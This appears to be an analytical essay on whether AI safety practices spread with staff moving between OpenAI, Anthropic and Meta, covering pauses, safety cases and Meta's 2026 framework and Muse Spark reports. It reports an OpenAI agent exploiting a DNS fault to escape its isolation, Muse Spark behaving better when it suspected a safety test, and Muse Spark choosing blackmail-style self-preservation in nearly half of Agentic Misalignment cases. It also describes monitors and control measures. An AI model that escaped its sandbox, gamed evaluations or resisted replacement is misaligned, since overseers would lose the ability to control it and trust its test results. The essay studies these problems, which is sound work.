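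During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without a connection to the internet. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they stop the job automatically. Staff can also halt it through a central system called the Control Room, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can access the internet, their Slack messages and the company's source code, so before then OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits and how easily people can monitor it.

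The table lists the main changes after Scandinaro's arrival, with the reasons OpenAI gave.

| Date in 2026 | Change | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and put its largest planned run on hold | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
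| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | Published early guidelines for safety cases | A "new era" that called for structured safety documents |
| November | Described the required reviews between stages | Stricter rules after the break-in |

An incident on 20 September led to that month's pause. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information exploited a fault in the setup of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. It then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October while it investigated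 and added two independent barriers.

OpenAI's August rules gave its teams 30 minutes to either dismiss the most serious kind of alert or pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, the teams took about five times as long. This looks like a gap between policy and practice, and the Control Room closes only part of it. Halting activity within 35 seconds of an order doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give one, although the automatic stop should now handle a case like this.

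These changes all came after Scandinaro arrived in February, but they cluster around the incidents in July and September. They also don't seem to be copied from Anthropic, his old employer. Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Scandinaro could still have argued for the pause, perhaps because he knew how Anthropic avoided one. A proper comparison would require a company that had suffered a similar break-in without hiring a safety leader from a rival, and there isn't one.

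There is also no traceable link to Scandinaro. OpenAI did not mention him when it announced the August pause, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who discussed the new monitoring with the press. This is weak evidence against Scandinaro's influence, because companies seldom credit individual employees for a rule. The disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team that same month gives some further reason to doubt his influence.

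There were other pressures too. METR and Redwood Research had investigated the break-in, and former researchers were publicly warning about the risks. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects those warnings, along with resignations and security disclosures, to Altman's suggestion in September that rival companies might pause together. Altman also expected very powerful models, which may have led to both Scandinaro's hiring and stricter rules.

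Scandinaro may have affected how well OpenAI carried out the changes. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed each research workload to decide which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Someone who had seen another frontier company handle similar risks could have made those decisions faster or better, but nothing public shows whether Scandinaro took part in them.

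### How safety cases reached OpenAI

Safety cases are better documented than the pauses. They were already standard in industries such as nuclear power when researchers began adapting them to frontier AI in a series of papers in 2024. Stelling and colleagues summarise the three main arguments a developer can make: that the model lacks the skill to cause serious harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model has the skill (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

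OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is incapable of dangerous hacking, because it has decided that the model meets its Critical threshold. OpenAI says alignment alone can't yet prevent harm during research, according to 日本時事新聞, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, which support a control argument. The isolation ends when staff or customers start using the model, so at the review between stages OpenAI has to replace that argument with one that relies more on alignment.

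Several people who had worked on safety cases elsewhere later joined OpenAI. Mikita Balesni and Korbak co-wrote a 2024 paper on how to make a safety case for a model that might scheme against its developers. Jasmine Wang came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own safety-case programme, and helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Her move is the most direct link between a recruit and a practice among the moves covered here, but she came from a government body rather than a rival company.

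Wang worked on OpenAI's safety cases, but no source documents that she or the other two persuaded anyone to adopt them. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's policy had called for safety-case reviews before some releases, so OpenAI could also have followed a competitor. In its September guidelines, OpenAI pointed to the example of other industries and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", meaning a goal it had adopted but not fully implemented.

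OpenAI published those guidelines three days before it was reported to have dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. In November it still presented safety cases as part of its approach, so it kept the idea after dismissing them. It is less clear whether its safety cases will be as well argued without them, since a weak safety case can have the same headings as a strong one.

### What the source firm loses

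A safety practice can spread while the company it came from gets worse at it. If the only researcher who can run a particular test moves to another firm, that firm gains the test, but the old firm can't run it until it trains a replacement.

This also complicates the difference-in-differences calculation. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each carry out half of the safety tests they should. A researcher then moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, after which Anthropic carries out 60% and OpenAI 40%. Using OpenAI as the comparison firm gives:

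(60 − 50) − (40 − 50) = 20 percentage points

Anthropic improved by only 10 points. The other 10 points of the difference come from OpenAI's decline, so the average for the two companies didn't change. A fair comparison needs a company that the move didn't affect, which is hard to find when a handful of companies constantly recruit from each other.

OpenAI has probably suffered some losses of this kind. Kokotajlo estimates that almost half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence left within a few months in 2024. Nolan reports that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. But these figures don't show which tests stopped, and OpenAI later hired experienced replacements.

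A firm that hires a safety researcher may not keep the knowledge they bring. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for Thinking Machines about six months later. If safety knowledge passes to colleagues as slowly as inventors' knowledge did in Singh and Agrawal's patent data, colleagues would learn little from someone who stayed only six months.

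Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic also tend to concentrate safety researchers at a company that already employs many of them, much as honest financial advisers gathered at firms with less misconduct. Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI seems more useful for spreading practices, though perhaps not by much. Stelling and colleagues gave the two companies' written policies almost the same score, so he may have found fewer differences than the companies' reputations suggest.

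### Staff who left for outside bodies

Some safety researchers have left AI companies but continued to work on AI safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's for METR in September. Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

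In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks politicians won't act while only the companies can see what their models do, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wants companies to report incidents and near misses and to let outsiders check whether they meet minimum standards. He writes that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in.

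If Benton's explanation is correct, a researcher who moves to another AI company can bring a better test but can't remove the pressure to release the next model before a competitor does. Engels plans to study how models become misaligned during training and whether companies' safeguards are good enough. METR can publish findings on such questions for every developer, whereas a company may keep them to itself.

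Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September. He wasn't on a safety team, but he is one of the few people to have compared the two companies in public. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself. According to 刘, he said many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the dangers to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to get there first because others would be less responsible. This is one man's impression, given as he quit, but it suggests that employees can share a safety researcher's worries without slowing down.

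People at outside bodies may already have influenced companies more than most recruits have. METR said in a job advertisement that several leading AI companies were building their own evaluation teams, inspired by its work. METR had a reason to overstate its influence because it was trying to attract applicants, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all credited or endorsed its work on safety policies.

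In November OpenAI began letting METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its safeguards from inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If Anthropic adopted similar rules, Benton might have to wait before assessing it. He could assess its competitors sooner, bringing them what he learned at Anthropic, within the limits of his confidentiality terms, without working for any of them.

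## Meta before and after its hiring of 2025 and 2026

Meta's hiring is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether safety practices move to a mainstream tech firm with the people it hires. Meta recruited heavily from AI companies in the summer of 2025. In April 2026 it replaced its frontier safety policy and began publishing long safety reports on its models. The recruits probably shaped the tests in those reports. It is much harder to show that they caused Meta to replace the policy and start publishing the reports, because a new law, a far more capable model and Meta's retreat from open weights all came within the same ten months.

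### The rules Meta had in 2025

Meta published its first policy, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul (Meta, 2025). The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta started from outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, and asked how much a model would help someone cause one. If the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome and Meta could find no adequate safeguard, Meta would rate the risk critical and stop development. If the model gave significant help without making the outcome possible, Meta would rate the risk high and hold back the release until safeguards had reduced it to moderate. An unnamed "leadership team" approved releases.

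The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for keeping its promise but objected that the framework dealt only with people misusing a model and ignored what an AI agent might do by itself. It also found the framework's use of the word "uniquely" unclear. If a rival's model could help an attacker just as much, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable anything.

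Two months later Meta released Llama 4 for anyone to download. In a model card passage quoted by ConductAtlas, Meta described recurring red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Meta said it focused especially on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, but the card gave no scores for the weapons and cyberattack tests. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of that year's transparency index, draws on the same card.

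In its 2025 framework, Meta partly answered complaints about secrecy by arguing that open release was a form of transparency, since outside researchers could test the model. It had also published its own hacking test, CyberSecEval. Before the new staff arrived, Meta therefore already had some safety practices and people who knew how to carry them out.

### The people who arrived

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. Over the summer Meta also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most of the well-known recruits built models. Shengjia Zhao, from OpenAI, became the unit's chief scientist.

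The safety staff are easier to trace to Scale than to any frontier AI company. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, lists its authors and many of their roles. Five of them had published with Scale's research teams in 2025:

- Summer Yue was the contact for the report.
- Zifan Wang led the work on how well the model resists attacks.
- Jeremy Kritz worked on the same subject.
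- Julian Michael was a senior contributor.
- Ziwen Han was a contributor.

Cristina Menghini led the whole report. She had co-written MASK, a test from Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that measures whether a model lies under pressure.

They worked alongside people who already knew the company, including Ivan Evtimov and Daniel Song, both core contributors, who had helped write CyberSecEval at Meta in 2023. Inventors seem to pass on what they know through this sort of joint work.

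Scale worked for several frontier AI companies but is not one itself. Meta's case is therefore better evidence on whether evaluation skills move with staff than on whether safety researchers who leave OpenAI or Anthropic take practices with them.

In June 2026 Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, and colleagues from the start-up Virtue AI joined Meta. The new policy was already two months old, so their arrival could not have caused the first changes.

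### What changed on paper

Meta's new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026, a day before Meta launched its Muse Spark model. It ends with a log of changes. The table combines that log with what Meta published about Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

| | February to April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
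| Main test for severe risk | Would "uniquely enable" a threat | Could "substantially contribute" to one |
| If risk is high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| If risk is critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | Chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk |
| Risk before safeguards | No level published for Llama 4 | High for chemical and biological weapons |
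| Outside testing | Subject experts, in general terms | Apollo Research and others, with some findings |
| Reported failures | Areas of concern, without scores | Specific weaknesses, with scores |

The new wording makes a threshold easier to reach, because a model can substantially contribute to an attack even if other models could too. But the consequences sound milder. For high risk, mostly the label changed, since the 2025 policy also allowed a release once safeguards reduced the danger. Meta gave up more at the critical level. Under the old policy, it would have paused development and limited access to a few experts. Under the new one, it tightens access to the model's weights and can continue development if safeguards reduce the risk.

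Loss of control means people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta looks for two earlier failures that could lead to this, which are losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta first gives a model fairly simple tests, such as software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If the model passes, Meta gives it harder ones, such as research that a senior engineer at Meta might do to improve AI.

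The policy also addresses some needs of safety staff in a large company. The chief AI officer must give the director of alignment and risk enough people, money and computing power. Meta withholds some tests from the teams that train the model, so they can't tune it to pass, and promises not to punish employees who report breaches in good faith. However, the director works under the chief AI officer, who is also responsible for Meta's progress in building models.

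### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch, although Meta had described the main findings on launch day. Its central finding is that, without safeguards, the model reached the high level for chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

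Meta applied its thresholds to a particular model and published the result, which is evidence of implementation. The evidence of effect is weaker. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Meta tested its own model with the product's safeguards on and tested GPT-5.4 through a developer API, which may lack the safeguards in OpenAI's own apps.

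Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. It called scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo in its written reasoning, and sometimes gave the fact that it was in a safety evaluation as a reason to behave well. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently with customers.

Meta followed up by having a second model read Muse Spark's reasoning. The second model found signs of suspicion in 17.6% of answers on public tests and 1.0% of those on Meta's private tests. Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or the private ones may have seemed more realistic.

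Muse Spark sometimes behaved better when it suspected a test. In one test, Meta asked about a chart but left out the image. The model invented an answer 14% of the time when it suspected a test and 32% when it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the questions that aroused it may also have been easier to answer honestly. Meta found significant differences in three evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities, and concluded that the launch decision was sound. The details are hard to check because Meta's figures are inconsistent. The summary gives different suspicion rates, 19.8% and 2.0%, and Meta says it compared 20 evaluations in one place and ten in another, where the table below lists nine.

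Another result shows that whether a model's behavior counts as acceptable can depend on where the company sets its limits. In Agentic Misalignment, a test by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, a model acts as an email assistant and can protect its goal or avoid replacement only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The new policy gives a maximum of 50% as an example of an acceptable result. Muse Spark's margin of error runs from about 43% to 53%, so its true rate could be over that limit.

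Meta published that limit on the day of the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the number before seeing the result. The limit applies only to models with certain skills, and Meta judged that Muse Spark's ability to work independently was still too weak to threaten human control. Meta's products also didn't use Muse Spark as an agent of this kind. Still, Meta reported this bad result when it could have left it out.

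### The reports that followed

Meta's later safety reports matter as much as its first because they show whether it repeated the practice. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) covers a version in which several copies of the model reason about a problem together. Meta ran fewer tests this time, arguing that a chat product without outside tools couldn't carry out most hacking. It named four organisations that had helped with the work on biological risks, including the nonprofit SecureBio. It also reported that the model's honesty score on MASK had fallen from 89.1% to 82.5%.

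Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July, the day Meta opened the model to outside developers. The agent tests became more relevant because developers could now connect the model to their own tools. Meta could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high cybersecurity risk. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
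|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking puzzles solved | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks using hidden instructions | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| MASK: honest answers | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Google DeepMind's situational awareness test | 29.3% | 55.1% |

Meta had promised in April to work on the self-preserving behaviour behind the 47.7%, and the fall to 1.1% suggests that it did. But version 1.1 was also much better at working out its own situation (last row), and Agentic Misalignment is a well-known public test, so some of the improvement could come from the model recognising the test.

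Meta disclosed less in July than in April about who made the decision. In April it identified the two responsible officers by title and described how legal, policy and risk teams had reviewed the launch. July's governance section was one paragraph and didn't mention the officers or the teams.

### Whether the recruits caused the change

The staff from Scale arrived about ten months before the new policy, which is long enough to design tests and short enough for a connection to be plausible. But Meta had promised in February 2025 to update its policy, so some change would have come without them.

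Meta's choice of tests followed its recruits' earlier work quite closely, a stronger link from people to practice than in most AI cases. The policy itself includes Menghini's MASK as a test and gives 40% as an example of a minimum score. Meta also used FORTRESS, a test of resistance to dangerous requests that Michael had worked on. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a third case, PropensityBench, which researchers at the university built with Scale.

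All these tests were public, though, and Meta also used tests from companies whose staff it hadn't necessarily hired for safety work. It used OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering and Google DeepMind's test of stealth.

Dawn Song's case shows that a link of this kind can be misleading. The April report used CyberGym and AIR-Bench, two tests she had co-written, before she joined Meta. Singh and Agrawal found the same pattern in patents, where firms cited inventors more than expected before hiring them. The July report, which came out after Song joined, added ExploitGym, another test she had co-written. But she and her co-authors had published it in May, so Meta could have used it without hiring her.

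Some of the other companies whose policies METR tracks offer a rough comparison. Microsoft and Amazon included risks from highly autonomous AI in their first policies that February, when Meta had not, so Meta moved closer to these competitors by adding loss of control. xAI made a MASK score a condition of release in August 2025, eight months before Meta put one in its policy, so a company could do this without Scale's former staff.

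A proper difference-in-differences estimate would need scores for all four companies from before and after Meta's hiring. Stelling and colleagues provide the earlier scores, having graded the four companies' 2025 policies and put Meta only slightly ahead. If someone graded the current policies on the same criteria, a much larger rise at Meta than at the other three would suggest that the recruits helped. The comparison would still cover only four companies, and the other three have hired from AI companies too.

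### The other explanations

Meta's own explanation is that its models became more capable. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) argues that advanced models need an advanced approach to safety, and doesn't mention the new staff. Meta's models did improve on a test of practical virology, where Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark 49.7%. A company whose model might help someone make a weapon has more reason to test it carefully. But greater capability is only part of the explanation, because it didn't oblige Meta to publish what Apollo found.

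The influence of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer in the text. The new policy defines a frontier model partly by the same amount of computing as the law, 10²⁶ operations. Meta's promises to summarise the risks of internal use for the authorities, and to protect staff who report a "specific and substantial danger", also correspond to the law. Europe's influence was probably less direct, since Meta had refused to sign the EU code.

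SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests, so it explains why Meta needed new rules and disclosures better than it explains what Meta measured. The idea of covering loss of control was also circulating at the time. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belonged, published its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) in the month of the Scale deal. The report listed advanced autonomous behaviour as one of three areas on which consensus was emerging. The November version of METR's template (2025) explicitly named loss of control.

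*Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as a turn away from open-weight models, which anyone could download. When a model runs only on Meta's servers, Meta can put filters around it, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses after launch. This makes "deploy with mitigations" a more realistic rule than it was for Llama. But outsiders cannot examine the weights, so they depend more on what Meta tells them.

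Meta may also have copied the form of its rivals' documents. OpenAI already had a "preparedness" framework and Anthropic a "scaling" policy, and both had published long reports with their models. Meta compared Muse Spark with their models on page after page. If Meta wanted to show that it had caught up with its rivals, it had a reason to publish similar documents.

Several of these causes stem from Mark Zuckerberg's decision to start again after Llama 4. According to Fortune (2026), Meta spent the nine months before the launch rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up, which means the work began around July 2025, just after the Scale deal. The decision led to the hiring and the more powerful model, and probably to the new safety documents as well. Singh and Agrawal could not fully rule out this kind of common cause in their patent data.

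The law and the new model probably made some change necessary, and the recruits probably influenced how well Meta carried it out. Without the recruits, Meta would probably still have published a new policy in 2026, but it might have run fewer tests and written a less candid report. This is an inference from the recruits' roles and earlier work, since nobody has measured their effect.

### What outsiders can't see

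No public document shows who drafted the new policy, who proposed inviting Apollo, or whether anyone argued against publishing the result. Yue may have been the director of alignment and risk, since she was the contact for the first report, but Meta refers to the director only by title. Meta also hasn't disclosed whether safety staff ever asked for a delay to Muse Spark, or got one.

Several of the recruits had worked together before, and the executive with the final say over releases had come from the same firm. Most safety researchers who join a large company lack this advantage, so even if the recruits did change Meta, a lone researcher who joins Amazon or Microsoft might have far less influence.

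Later releases could show whether the practice has become routine. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page for developers, lists versions 1.2 and 1.3 of the model. The policy requires a new report only when a model's abilities have grown materially or it has changed in another important way, so Meta has some room to decide that a version doesn't need one. The contact for the reports was Yue in April, Yue and Nathaniel Li in June, and Li alone in July. If equally detailed reports keep coming as the people behind the first one move to other work, the practice will no longer depend on them.
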